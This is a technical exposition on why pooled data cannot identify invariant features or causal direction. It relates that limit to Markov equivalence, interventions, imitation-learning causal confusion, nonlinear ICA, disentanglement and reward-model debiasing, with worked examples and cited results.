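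In the rival, the spurious feature causes the label. The probability of the label $+1$ rises smoothly from 15% to 85% as this feature increases, which seems reasonable. But the label then causes the other feature, whose density given the label jumps by a factor of nine at zero. Someone who expects smooth densities might reject the rival for that reason.

But the original also has a jump, because the probability of the label $+1$ goes from 10% to 90% when the invariant feature crosses zero. Which jump is more natural depends on what the variables stand for, and someone who knows the subject may have good reasons to choose one. With processes A and B there is no such reason to prefer one, because both consist of a fair coin followed by two noisy copies.

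### The definition of an invariant feature

The theorem also depends on defining invariant features as direct causes, a definition that covers even changes nobody has made yet. Lopez-Paz argues that a claim of invariance is incomplete until someone specifies the changes it covers, and that nobody can know the relevant changes in advance.

Even with labels, the training environments may contain too few changes to single out the direct causes. The simulations in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) illustrate this with two features and 200 data points per environment. In two of the simulations, two sets of features are invariant across the first two environments. Adding a third environment leaves only the first feature invariant in one simulation and only the pair in the other.

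One could define invariance without causal language by calling features invariant if the label's distribution given them is the same in all training environments. The published proof does not cover this definition because it constructs no environments. The split does cover it for the binary example, where environment labels rule out colour as invariant under process A and shape under process B.

### Is the theorem trivial?

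People who work on causal inference may find little new in Theorem 1, because they have long known that many causal models fit the same distribution, and the inverse distribution function is a standard tool for simulating random variables. Bing, Wahl and colleagues begin *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* by writing that learning causal representations without assumptions is "known to be fundamentally impossible". Lin and colleagues compare their theorem to existing results on causal discovery, independent component analysis and disentangled representations.

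The objection is mathematically correct. But other researchers, including Creager and colleagues, were publishing methods that seemed to identify invariant features from pooled data, which the theorem rules out. No such method can work for every process, so its successes must depend on some property of the process that cannot be inferred from the pooled data.

Lin and colleagues point out that the method of Creager and colleagues needs its first-stage model to rely heavily on the spurious features. They also built a version of the coloured digits that follows process B. The method's test accuracy was 67.2% on the original digits and 17.8% on the new version. They concluded that researchers should state such assumptions more explicitly.

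Strong claims continued after the theorem appeared. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) presents an algorithm that finds environments without human supervision and reports that they give invariant learning methods "oracle performance". This may well be true on the data sets in its experiments, but the algorithm would receive the same pooled data under process A and process B, so it would find the same environments under both. Lopez-Paz cites it as an exception to the usual practice of having people choose the environments. The algorithm replaces that choice with the assumption that the confident mistakes its classifiers make on held-out examples come from spurious correlations.

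Chen and colleagues started from the impossibility result and stated the assumptions under which they expected to avoid it. Because they stated these assumptions explicitly, we can see that variation consistency does not exclude processes A and B.

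## Causal discovery meets the same limit, and interventions remove it

Lin and colleagues' impossibility result has an older counterpart in *causal discovery*, the attempt to infer from data which variables cause which. Processes A and B are a standard example. Drawing them as graphs shows why pooled data cannot distinguish them and why either an environment label or an experiment can.

### Causal graphs and Markov equivalence

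A *directed acyclic graph* shows the structure of a causal model without its equations. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no sequence of arrows leads back to where it started. If the noise terms are independent, the graph implies that some variables are independent of others, whatever the equations are.

In a chain $X\to Z\to Y$ or a fork $X\leftarrow Z\to Y$, $X$ and $Y$ are usually dependent but become independent once we know $Z$. In a *collider*, $X\to Z\leftarrow Y$, knowing the common effect $Z$ makes its otherwise independent causes dependent. For example, suppose a car fails to start only if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and the two faults are unrelated. Among cars that fail to start, any with a full tank must have a flat battery.

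Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same conditional independences. This happens when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes are not connected to each other. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 such classes. Several algorithms can recover the class from passive observations (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012, *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, first presented in 2005). Independence tests alone cannot determine which graph in the class is correct.

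With two variables there is no room for a collider, so $X\to Y$ and $Y\to X$ are equivalent. If the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, nothing else in the distribution reveals the direction either. Compare

$$\begin{aligned}
X\to Y:\quad & X=N_1, && Y=2X+N_2, && \mathrm{Var}(N_1)=1,\ \mathrm{Var}(N_2)=1,\\
Y\to X:\quad & Y=M_1, && X=0.4\,Y+M_2, && \mathrm{Var}(M_1)=5,\ \mathrm{Var}(M_2)=0.2.
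\end{aligned}$$

With all means zero, both models give $X$ a variance of 1, $Y$ a variance of 5 and the pair a covariance of 2, so they are observationally equivalent. They differ only under intervention. If someone sets $X$ to 3, the average of $Y$ is 6 in the first model and 0 in the second.

### The two processes as graphs

Process A, in which the shape causes the label, is the chain $X_1\to Y\to X_2$. Process B is the reverse chain, $X_2\to Y\to X_1$. Both connect the same pairs and neither has a collider, so they are Markov equivalent. The only independence they imply is between shape and colour given the label. This holds in the pooled data, where the colour matches the label 85% of the time whether or not the shape does.

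The class has a third member, the fork $X_1\leftarrow Y\to X_2$, in which neither feature causes the label. Pooled data can exclude graphs outside the class. If shape and colour were separate causes of the label, with no other connection between them, they would agree half the time, but they agree in 67.5% of the pooled examples. Under faithfulness, the pooled data therefore reduce the 25 candidate graphs to three. Shape is the invariant feature in one of these, colour is in another, and neither is in the third.

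Recording the environment adds a fourth variable, $E$. Only the equation of the spurious feature differs between environments, so $E$ has a single arrow:

$$\text{A:}\quad X_1\to Y\to X_2\leftarrow E\qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad X_2\to Y\to X_1\leftarrow E.$$

These graphs are not equivalent. $E$ connects to a different feature in each, and each has a collider at its spurious feature. In process A, the only path between $E$ and the label passes through the collider at $X_2$. Knowing the shape leaves that path closed, while knowing the colour opens it. The match rates in the two environments show the same pattern:

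| | Label and environment, given the shape | Label and environment, given the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Process A | Independent (75% and 75%) | Dependent (80% and 90%) |
| Process B | Dependent (80% and 70%) | Independent (85% and 85%) |

For each set of features, invariant learning's stability test thus checks whether the label is conditionally independent of $E$ given those features. The test requires a column for $E$. Without one, the environment's influence on the spurious feature becomes part of that feature's noise, and the graph is a chain again.

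The collider in process A fixes only the direction of the arrow from the label to the colour. The arrow between shape and label can point either way without creating a collider at $Y$. This is why even labelled data could not distinguish process A from one in which the label comes first.

As before, we can determine this causal direction by also varying how common each shape is across environments. If the shape causes the label, and shape 1 makes up 60% of the digits in one environment and 40% in the other, the share of examples labelled 1 falls from 55% to 45%, but among digits of the same shape it is the same in both environments. If the label causes the shape, changing the shape's equation does not change how common each label is.

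### What an intervention changes

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim et al., 2022) studies interventions that fix chosen variables at set values. This deletes the arrows into those variables in the causal graph. Anything that still changes when they are set to different values must be their effect.

For the coloured digits, the predictions are easy to calculate:

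| | Share labelled 1 among examples observed with this value | After setting the value, process A | After setting the value, process B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape = 1 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Colour = 1 | 85% | 50% | 85% |

If someone takes 20 examples and sets the colour of each to 1, about 10 will get the label 1 under process A and about 17 under process B. Each of these examples raises the log-likelihood ratio for the true process by about 0.3 on average, compared with 0.017 for a passively collected example with an environment label.

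An intervention on colour has to recolour the image and then run the labelling process again, for instance by showing the new image to an annotator who has not seen the original. If stored images are recoloured but keep their old labels, the new colour cannot affect those labels. Training on such images teaches a model to ignore colour, which is right under process A and wrong under process B.

Bareinboim and colleagues arrange causal questions in three layers: what we see, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case had things been different. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the facts at a lower layer do not determine all the facts at a higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being an exception. Between the first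 and second layers there are no exceptions, because for every model, some other model produces the same observations but predicts a different result for at least one intervention.

The proof of this step uses hidden common causes. If the observed variables depend on each other, a single hidden variable can determine all of them. In the digits example, this variable could select one of the eight combinations of shape, colour and label, each with the same probability as in the pooled data. Neither shape nor colour would then affect the label, so repainting the digits would not change it.

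One variable can also affect another even when the two are independent in the observed data. In one example, two fair coins determine whether a patient is treated and whether the patient recovers. Patients are treated only if their coins match. Those whose first coin shows 1 recover with or without treatment. Those whose coins show 0 and then 1 would recover if treated, but they never are, because their coins differ. Those with two 0s don't recover either way. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients therefore recover, so treatment and recovery are independent. If everyone were treated, three quarters would recover.

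Excluding hidden common causes would rule out both of these constructions, but not process B, whose noise terms are independent. The theorem of Lin and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because it shows that a rival exists even among models without hidden common causes, as long as the spurious features carry information about the label.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach the same conclusion about the first two layers. They also ask whether data could support the assumptions people use to get past such limits. For the step from the second layer to the third, they prove that no hypothesis strong enough to license every counterfactual inference from experimental data can be verified statistically, even by experiments. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a finite, deterministic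 version of the gap between observation and intervention and measures how far one must move beyond the observations to close it.

Causal inference from observations can still sometimes work, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. Assuming faithfulness, for example, often lets researchers recover parts of the graph. In the digits example, this assumption reduced the candidate graphs to three.

### How many experiments are enough

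Eberhardt and colleagues calculate how many experiments one needs in the worst case to recover the whole graph of $N$ variables. If each experiment randomizes a single variable, the number is $N-1$ for more than two variables. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables at once, independently of each other, the number is

$$\lfloor \log_2 N\rfloor+1,$$

which includes a round of passive observation where one is necessary. The house-price data of Lin and colleagues have 17 predictors and a price, so recovering their full graph could take 17 experiments of the first kind or five of the second. For 1,000 variables, the numbers are 999 and 10.

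The logarithm comes from testing many pairs at once. To find the direction of an arrow between two variables, an experiment must randomize one of them and leave the other alone. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so three experiments test the direction of every pair. Variable 111 is randomized every time, though, so these experiments can't show what influences it. A fourth round, with no randomization, shows which variables it is connected to.

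These counts assume no unmeasured common causes, no feedback and no selection of the sample, and that each experiment reveals the independences exactly. They leave out sampling error, so they don't show how many examples each experiment needs.

A single experiment is enough in principle to find only the direct causes of one label, if the experimenter can randomize all the features at once, independently of each other. The label then depends only on its direct causes. It would depend on the shape in process A, on the colour in process B, and on neither feature in the fork. With images, the difficulty comes earlier, because the experimenter has to work out what the features are before randomizing them.

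### Environments as interventions with unknown targets

In a designed experiment, the researcher knows which variable changed, how it changed and for which examples. When an environment changes by itself, the researcher usually doesn't know which variable changed or how, but the environment label still records which examples were affected. The researcher can then test which relations differ between environments to help work out which variables the arrows from $E$ point to. Pooling the data removes the labels, so the researcher no longer knows which examples were affected either.

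Economists call such accidental interventions *natural experiments*. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) gives a well-known example, David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants after New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The comparison between the states provides the information about cause. If someone removed the state and date from every row, the remaining data on wages and staff numbers would be compatible with wages affecting employment, employment affecting wages, or local demand affecting both.

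### Restricting the form of the equations

Some methods find causal directions without environment labels or experiments by assuming a particular form for the equations. Shimizu and colleagues introduced the best-known one in 2006 for linear models with non-Gaussian noise. Ibeling and Icard note that if the noise terms are also independent, observational data determine every model in this class.

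An example with two variables shows why the shape of the noise matters. Let $X$ and $N$ be independent and uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and let $Y=X+N$. Regressing $Y$ on $X$ leaves the residual $N$, which is independent of $X$. Regressing $X$ on $Y$ gives a slope of one half and leaves

$$R=X-\tfrac12Y=\tfrac12(X-N),\qquad |R|\le 1-\tfrac12|Y|.$$

This residual is uncorrelated with $Y$ but not independent of it. It can lie anywhere between $-1$ and $1$ when $Y=0$, but only between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ when $Y=1.8$. Only the correct direction leaves a residual that is independent of the supposed cause. If $X$ and $N$ were Gaussian with equal variances, their sum and difference would be independent, so both directions would pass the test.

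Hoyer and colleagues extended the idea in 2008 to nonlinear equations of the form $Y=f(X)+N$. Fitting the equation in the correct direction again leaves noise that is independent of the input, while fitting it in reverse usually does not. Gaussian noise is usually no longer an obstacle, because a nonlinear $f$ can make the two directions distinguishable.

A binary version of this assumption is that a cause produces errors at the same rate for all its values. It would identify the cause in a slightly altered version of the digits. Suppose 60% of the digits have shape 1 and the label still differs from the shape 25% of the time, whichever shape it is. The shape then differs from the label in 18% of the examples labelled 1 and 33% of those labelled 0. These rates are unequal, so under the assumption the label did not cause the shape. The theorem still supplies a rival, but the rival's error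 rates are unequal, so the assumption rules it out. The assumption does not help with the original processes A and B, where both shapes and both colours are equally common and all the error rates are equal in both directions.

The assumption can also fail because of the changes that make a feature spurious. Suppose $X_2=bY+N$, where $N$ has variance 1 and $b$ is 0.5 in one environment and 1.5 in another of equal size. In the pooled data, regressing $X_2$ on $Y$ gives a slope of 1 and a residual with variance $1+Y^2/4$ given $Y$. The residual depends on $Y$ even though $Y$ is the cause, so a method that assumes constant noise variance will reject the correct direction.

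Montagna and Locatello tested four methods of this family on simulated data that violated their assumptions. All the noise was Gaussian, and each equation was either linear or a random neural network in which the noise was not simply added to the output. None of the four, including the one by Shimizu and colleagues, ordered the variables from cause to effect any better than random ordering would.

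### Two auxiliary environments

Montagna and Locatello also prove that a learner does not need these restrictions if it has a base environment and two sufficiently different auxiliary ones, all labelled. Their theorem allows arbitrary nonlinear equations and any number of variables, provided that the map $f$ from the noise terms $S$ to the observed variables $X$ is smooth and invertible. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) had already given a result for Gaussian noise with the same number of environments. Before that, comparable results for general nonlinear models required more environments as the number of variables grew.

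The proof looks for a *sink*, a variable that causes none of the others. Let $p^0$ be the density in the base environment and $p^1$ and $p^2$ the densities in the auxiliary ones. For each variable, define

$$\Delta_{e,i}(x)=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big[\log p^0(x)-\log p^e(x)\big],\qquad R_i(x)=\frac{\Delta_{1,i}(x)}{\Delta_{2,i}(x)}.$$

Each log-density is the sum of a part from the noise and a part that describes how $f$ stretches space. Since $f$ is the same everywhere, the second part cancels in the difference. If $X_i$ is a sink, what remains is

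$$\Delta_{e,i}=\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{d}{ds_i}\big[\log p^0(s_i)-\log p^e(s_i)\big].$$

The first factor still depends on the unknown equations, but it is the same for both auxiliary environments and cancels in the ratio, which is why the method needs two of them. $R_i$ is then a function of the sink's own noise, which is independent of all the other variables. If $X_i$ causes another variable, the noise of its effects also enters the ratio and makes it depend on other variables. The learner can therefore find a sink by testing for independence, remove it and repeat until it has ordered all the variables.

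The theorem assumes an acyclic graph, no hidden common causes, and faithfulness, including for the ratios. It also requires the distribution of every noise term to change between environments. Montagna and Locatello acknowledge that this requirement can be strong for large graphs. They show that one can detect from the data when it fails, but leave open how much of the graph one can still recover then.

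The requirement includes the label's noise, so the label's distribution given its direct causes can also change, which is awkward for invariant learning. This theorem and the stability test of Peters and colleagues therefore apply to different situations. Neither applies to pooled data, which supply a single density and no differences to compare.

On the simulated data described above, an algorithm based on the proof ordered the variables much better than chance, using 3,000 observations from each of three environments. Its ordering ruled out about 10% of the true arrows in graphs with three variables and 30% in graphs with 20. Montagna and Locatello built the algorithm mainly to check the theory and have not tested it on real data.

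### Imitation learning, where the learner can act

A program that learns to drive from recorded pairs of situations and human actions faces the same ambiguity about what caused the actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that sees the light can predict braking well from it, since a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later. When the model itself drives, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking.

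De Haan and colleagues created this situation in five standard control tasks: MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the input, where it appeared as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. Both versions predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well or failed completely. In Pong, these networks had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when they played.

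They found the same pattern in results that Wang and colleagues had published on driving in a realistic video game, where some networks also received the car's recent positions:

| Input | Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

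The numbers of collisions varied widely between runs, but every measure of driving points the same way, against the measure on recorded data.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues treated each subset of the $n$ input variables as a candidate set of causes. They trained one network to imitate the expert under all $2^n$ candidates by hiding a random subset of the inputs at each step. They then either ran the network with different subsets and observed only the total reward of each run, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the candidates' predicted actions differed most. Pong had 30 input variables and so about a billion candidates, too many to try separately, so they estimated a weight for each variable from the results of all the trials.

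In MountainCar and Hopper, the method selected the correct causes, and tens of trial runs brought the reward close to that of a network that had never seen the previous action. A competing method that also learns by acting needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, trial runs fully restored performance to the level of a network with the same image encoder but no previous action on the screen. Querying the expert helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

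Their method needs inputs that separate causes from other variables. When they mixed the MountainCar inputs with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. Apart from the published driving results, their evidence comes from simple tasks in which they added the misleading variable themselves.

Later work relies less on interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recorded demonstrations. It needs no trial runs because it assumes from the start that the previous action is the misleading variable, which de Haan and colleagues used interaction to discover. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues keep a limited form of intervention. The learner chooses the state in which each run begins, without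 questioning the expert or having access to a reward. Under their assumptions, the method never hides a variable that influences the expert, though it may keep some that do not. They demonstrated it on two simulated systems, a cart that balances a pole and a robot arm that reaches for a target.

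## Nonlinear independent component analysis has the same gap

In processes A and B, the learner receives the shape and the colour as separate variables. A learner that works from images receives only pixels and must first recover the features that produced them. Independent component analysis (ICA) studies this problem, usually without labels. In the standard example, several people talk at once, microphones each record a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone.

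Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, write the general problem as

$$x=f(s),\qquad p(s)=\prod_{i=1}^n p_i(s_i).$$

The $n$ *sources* $s_i$ are independent and unobserved, the $n$ variables in $x$ are observed, and $f$ is an unknown, smooth, invertible *mixing function*. The goal of ICA is to find a function that turns $x$ back into independent components. These components are usually the true sources if $f$ is linear, but they may not be if $f$ can be any smooth invertible function.

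### Linear mixtures

Suppose $x=As$, where $A$ is an unknown square matrix and the sources $s$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating them gives another set of independent sources with the same distribution, and a learner cannot tell the two sets apart. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) note in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis. Counting unknowns also shows that the data cannot determine $A$. With ten observed variables, $A$ has 100 entries, but a Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fixed by its variances and covariances, of which there are only 55.

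Non-Gaussian sources break the symmetry, just as non-Gaussian noise can reveal the direction of a cause. A mixture of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a learner can recover the sources by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the observed variables. Linear ICA is identifiable if at most one source is Gaussian. The order and scale of the sources remain unknown, but this rarely matters.

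### Turning any data into independent components

With a nonlinear $f$, the learner also cannot know the units of each source, because $s_1^3$ is independent of $s_2$ whenever $s_1$ is. That ambiguity is still harmless, but variables that combine several sources can also be independent of each other, which is a serious problem. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

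One construction goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois. Replace the first observed variable by the proportion of the data at or below it, $y_1=P(X_1\le x_1)$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Then do the same for the second variable, but compare each value only with examples that have the same $x_1$. Continuing in this way gives

$$y_i=P(X_i\le x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Each $y_i$ is uniform whatever the earlier variables are, so it is independent of them.

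For example, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, and suppose we observe $x_1=s_1+s_2$ and $x_2=s_2$. Given the total $x_1$, the second waiting time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $x_1$. The construction therefore gives

$$y_1=1-(1+x_1)e^{-x_1},\qquad y_2=\frac{x_2}{x_1}=\frac{s_2}{s_1+s_2}.$$

The two outputs are independent, but each depends on both sources. When the sources are (1, 1), the outputs are 0.59 and 0.50. Raising only the first source to 3 changes them to 0.91 and 0.25.

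Knowing that the true sources are exponential would not help. Applying $-\ln(1-y)$ to each output gives $x_1-\ln(1+x_1)$ and $\ln(x_1/s_1)$, which are independent and exponential with mean 1, like the true sources. Someone who knew that the mixing was linear could reject this solution, because its components are not linear functions of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The result also depends on which variable comes first. Since $x_2$ is one of the sources, starting with $x_2$ gives the true sources, though in different units. Both orders produce independent components, so we cannot tell from the data which order recovers the true sources. The proof that pooled data cannot identify invariant features uses the same construction in reverse, turning uniform noise into variables in any causal order we choose.

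Gresele and colleagues point out that the construction gives independent components even if the data never had independent sources. Finding such components is therefore no evidence that they existed before the analysis.

### Rotating the sources

A different construction starts from a correct solution and produces infinitely many incorrect ones. It converts each source to a standard Gaussian variable, rotates the Gaussians, and converts them back. If $F$ applies each source's distribution function, $\Phi$ applies the standard Gaussian one, and $R$ is the rotation, the whole map is

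$$a(s)=F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(R\,\Phi^{-1}(F(s))\big)\Big).$$

The rotation leaves the distribution of the Gaussians unchanged, so $a(s)$ has the same distribution as $s$. The table shows the steps for two uniform sources and a rotation of 45 degrees.

| True sources | Converted to Gaussians | After rotation | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
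| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Only the second original source changes between the last two rows, but both new sources change. Any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees mixes the sources in this way. A suitable mixing function turns the new sources into the same data, so a learner could reject the result only by knowing something about the mixing function.

### Disentangled representations

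In the 2010s, machine learning researchers tried to train networks to separate the factors behind an image, such as an object's shape, size and position, without telling the networks what the factors were. In a *disentangled* representation, changing one factor changes only one coordinate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that networks cannot learn such a representation this way without further assumptions.

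Their theorem takes any $d>1$ factors $z$ whose joint density is a product of separate densities. It states that infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. Changing any one of the original factors therefore changes all the new ones.

The proof uses the rotation construction but needs an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Locatello and colleagues use $A=I-2vv^{\top}$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. For example, if $v=(1/2,\sqrt3/2)$, the entries of $A$ are $\pm1/2$ and $-\sqrt3/2$. By the chain rule, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j$ is $A_{ij}$ times nonzero factors, so it is also nonzero. Since $z$ and $f(z)$ can generate the same images, an algorithm trained only on images learns the same representation from both, and that representation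 cannot be disentangled with respect to both $z$ and $f(z)$.

Locatello and colleagues describe the theorem as perhaps unsurprising and do not conclude that the task is hopeless in practice. Real images may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method then needs an inductive bias that matches the data.

They also tested existing methods by training 12,600 models, covering six methods, seven image data sets and six strengths of regularization, with 50 random seeds for each combination. All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, and all used the same architecture. Because the data sets came with the true factors, Locatello and colleagues could score each model's disentanglement, using six measures.

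The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The lucky runs are also hard to recognize. Computing any of the six scores requires either many examples with known factors or access to the process that generated the images. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that need neither, including the reconstruction error, and found no clear relation to the scores. They then picked the setting that did best on one score and one data set, and compared a model with that setting and a new random seed to a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well.

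| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The right-hand column applies to a new data set with no known factors, and there choosing carefully was only slightly better than choosing at random.

The experiment fits the theorem but does not test it directly. Runs with different seeds can also differ because optimization stopped at a poor solution. Locatello and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and acknowledge that other values might have given some methods better results. The failure to recognize good runs is closer to what the theorem predicts. It resembles validation under processes A and B, where a model that uses colour scores better on held-out pooled data whether or not colour is the cause.

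### What an auxiliary variable adds

The sources become identifiable if their distributions change with something that the learner observes. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this an auxiliary variable, $u$. It could be the time of a recording, its position in an image or a class label. Gresele and colleagues also list the index of the environment. The sources must be independent given $u$:

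$$\log p(s\mid u)=\sum_{i=1}^n q_i(s_i,u).$$

Environment labels can rule out a rotation that the pooled data allow. Suppose two sources are independent and standard Gaussian in the pooled data, which come equally from two environments. The first source is positive 25% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other, but its absolute value has the same distribution in both. The second source does not change. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives two variables that are independent in the pooled data. But within each environment, the first source has variance 0.84 and the second has variance 1, so the rotated variables have a correlation of about −0.09, which a learner with environment labels can detect.

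To exclude every false solution, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner require at least $2n+1$ values of $u$ that affect the sources in sufficiently different ways. With ten sources, that means 21 values. The number comes from comparing the true sources with any rival solution $y$. Write each source as a function of the rival components, $s_i=v_i(y)$, and let $\Delta q_i$ be the change in $q_i$ between a baseline value of $u$ and another value. The unknown mixing function cancels from the comparison, as it does in Montagna and Locatello's proof about causal graphs. Independence of the rival components then implies, for any two of them $y_j$ and $y_k$,

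$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\Delta q_i''(s_i)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k}+\Delta q_i'(s_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_k}\right]=0.$$

Each source has two unknown terms, and each value of $u$ beyond the baseline gives one equation. If $2n$ of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknown terms must be zero. Each source then depends on only one rival component, so the rival differs from the truth only in the order and units of the sources.

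Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner describe sufficient variation as the only assumption in their theorem that is not weak or natural. A source whose distribution never changes cannot meet this requirement. Adding more values of $u$ does not always help. Suppose all the sources are Gaussian with variance 1, and only their means differ between environments. After any rotation, the resulting variables are still independent and Gaussian with variance 1 in every environment, however many there are. When $u$ has such a simple effect, an unknown linear mixing of the sources can remain, although linear ICA may be able to remove it.

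Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner estimate the sources by training a network to distinguish real pairs $(x,u)$ from pairs with $u$ shuffled. If the theorem's conditions hold and data are unlimited, the network's hidden units recover the sources. An earlier method by Hyvärinen and Morioka cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to recognize which segment each observation came from. Neither method can be used when the examples are in random order and nothing else was recorded.

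Khemakhem and colleagues used the same conditional independence assumption in 2020 and extended the definition of identifiability to noisy observations, where knowing $f$ is not enough to recover the exact sources.

A second measurement of the same sources can replace $u$. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) gives the example of several people's brain responses to the same stimulus. The measurements must differ, since an exact copy adds no information, and the difference must be complex enough. For example, the paper's condition fails if the second measurement reflects the sources plus independent Gaussian noise.

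### Restricting the mixing function or the sources

Other results need no auxiliary variable because they exclude most mixing functions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that two sources are identifiable up to a rotation if the mixing function is *conformal*, meaning that it preserves angles. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes a sparse pattern of influence between sources and observed variables. This assumption can be reasonable for microphones that pick up only nearby speakers, but it would be hard to defend for the coloured digits, where a pixel's value depends on both shape and colour.

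Gresele and colleagues assume that the sources influence the data in ways that are not tuned to each other. Specifically, they require the directions in which $x$ moves when each source changes to be at right angles. They show that this excludes a large class of false solutions, including many produced by the two constructions above. An older criterion based on similar reasoning does not exclude the solutions from Darmois's construction, because they always have uniform sources and any solution with uniform sources satisfies the criterion.

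The assumption can also exclude the correct solution. In the waiting-time example, increasing $s_1$ moves the data in the direction (1, 0) and increasing $s_2$ moves them in the direction (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so a method that requires right angles would reject the true sources.

One can also restrict the mixing function and the sources together. Suppose $f$ is *piecewise affine*, meaning that each of its pieces is an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), as in many neural networks, and the sources follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Within one piece, the data then also follow a Gaussian mixture, and the density of such a mixture in any small region determines it everywhere. Two such models that fit the same data must therefore have source distributions that differ only by an affine map. The learner does not need to observe which Gaussian produced each example.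 But an affine map can still mix the sources, so separating them requires a further assumption.

### Removing bias from reward models

Language model developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people in the training data tend to prefer longer responses, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of recovering hidden factors. It assumes that an invertible function produces each prompt and response from spurious factors $Z_S$ and bias-free factors $Z_C$.

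In their first setting, the learner observes a *surrogate* $S$ for the bias, such as the length of the response. $S$ plays the role of $u$, and only the spurious factors depend on it. Ng and colleagues want to recover the bias-free factors $Z_C$ only as a block, so these factors may remain mixed with each other but not with the spurious ones. They prove that this is possible if the probability of every event that involves the spurious factors differs between at least two values of $S$. Earlier work by Kong and colleagues needed $2n_S+1$ values for $n_S$ spurious factors, because it first identified each spurious factor separately.

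The condition is much stronger than it may seem from the number two. Suppose accuracy and clarity are the bias-free factors, both standard Gaussian and independent of each other and of length. Now rotate this pair by an angle that depends on length. At every length, the rotated variables are still independent standard Gaussians, so we cannot detect the rotation by recording length. Yet a reward model trained on the rotated pair could score two equally accurate and clear responses differently because one is longer.

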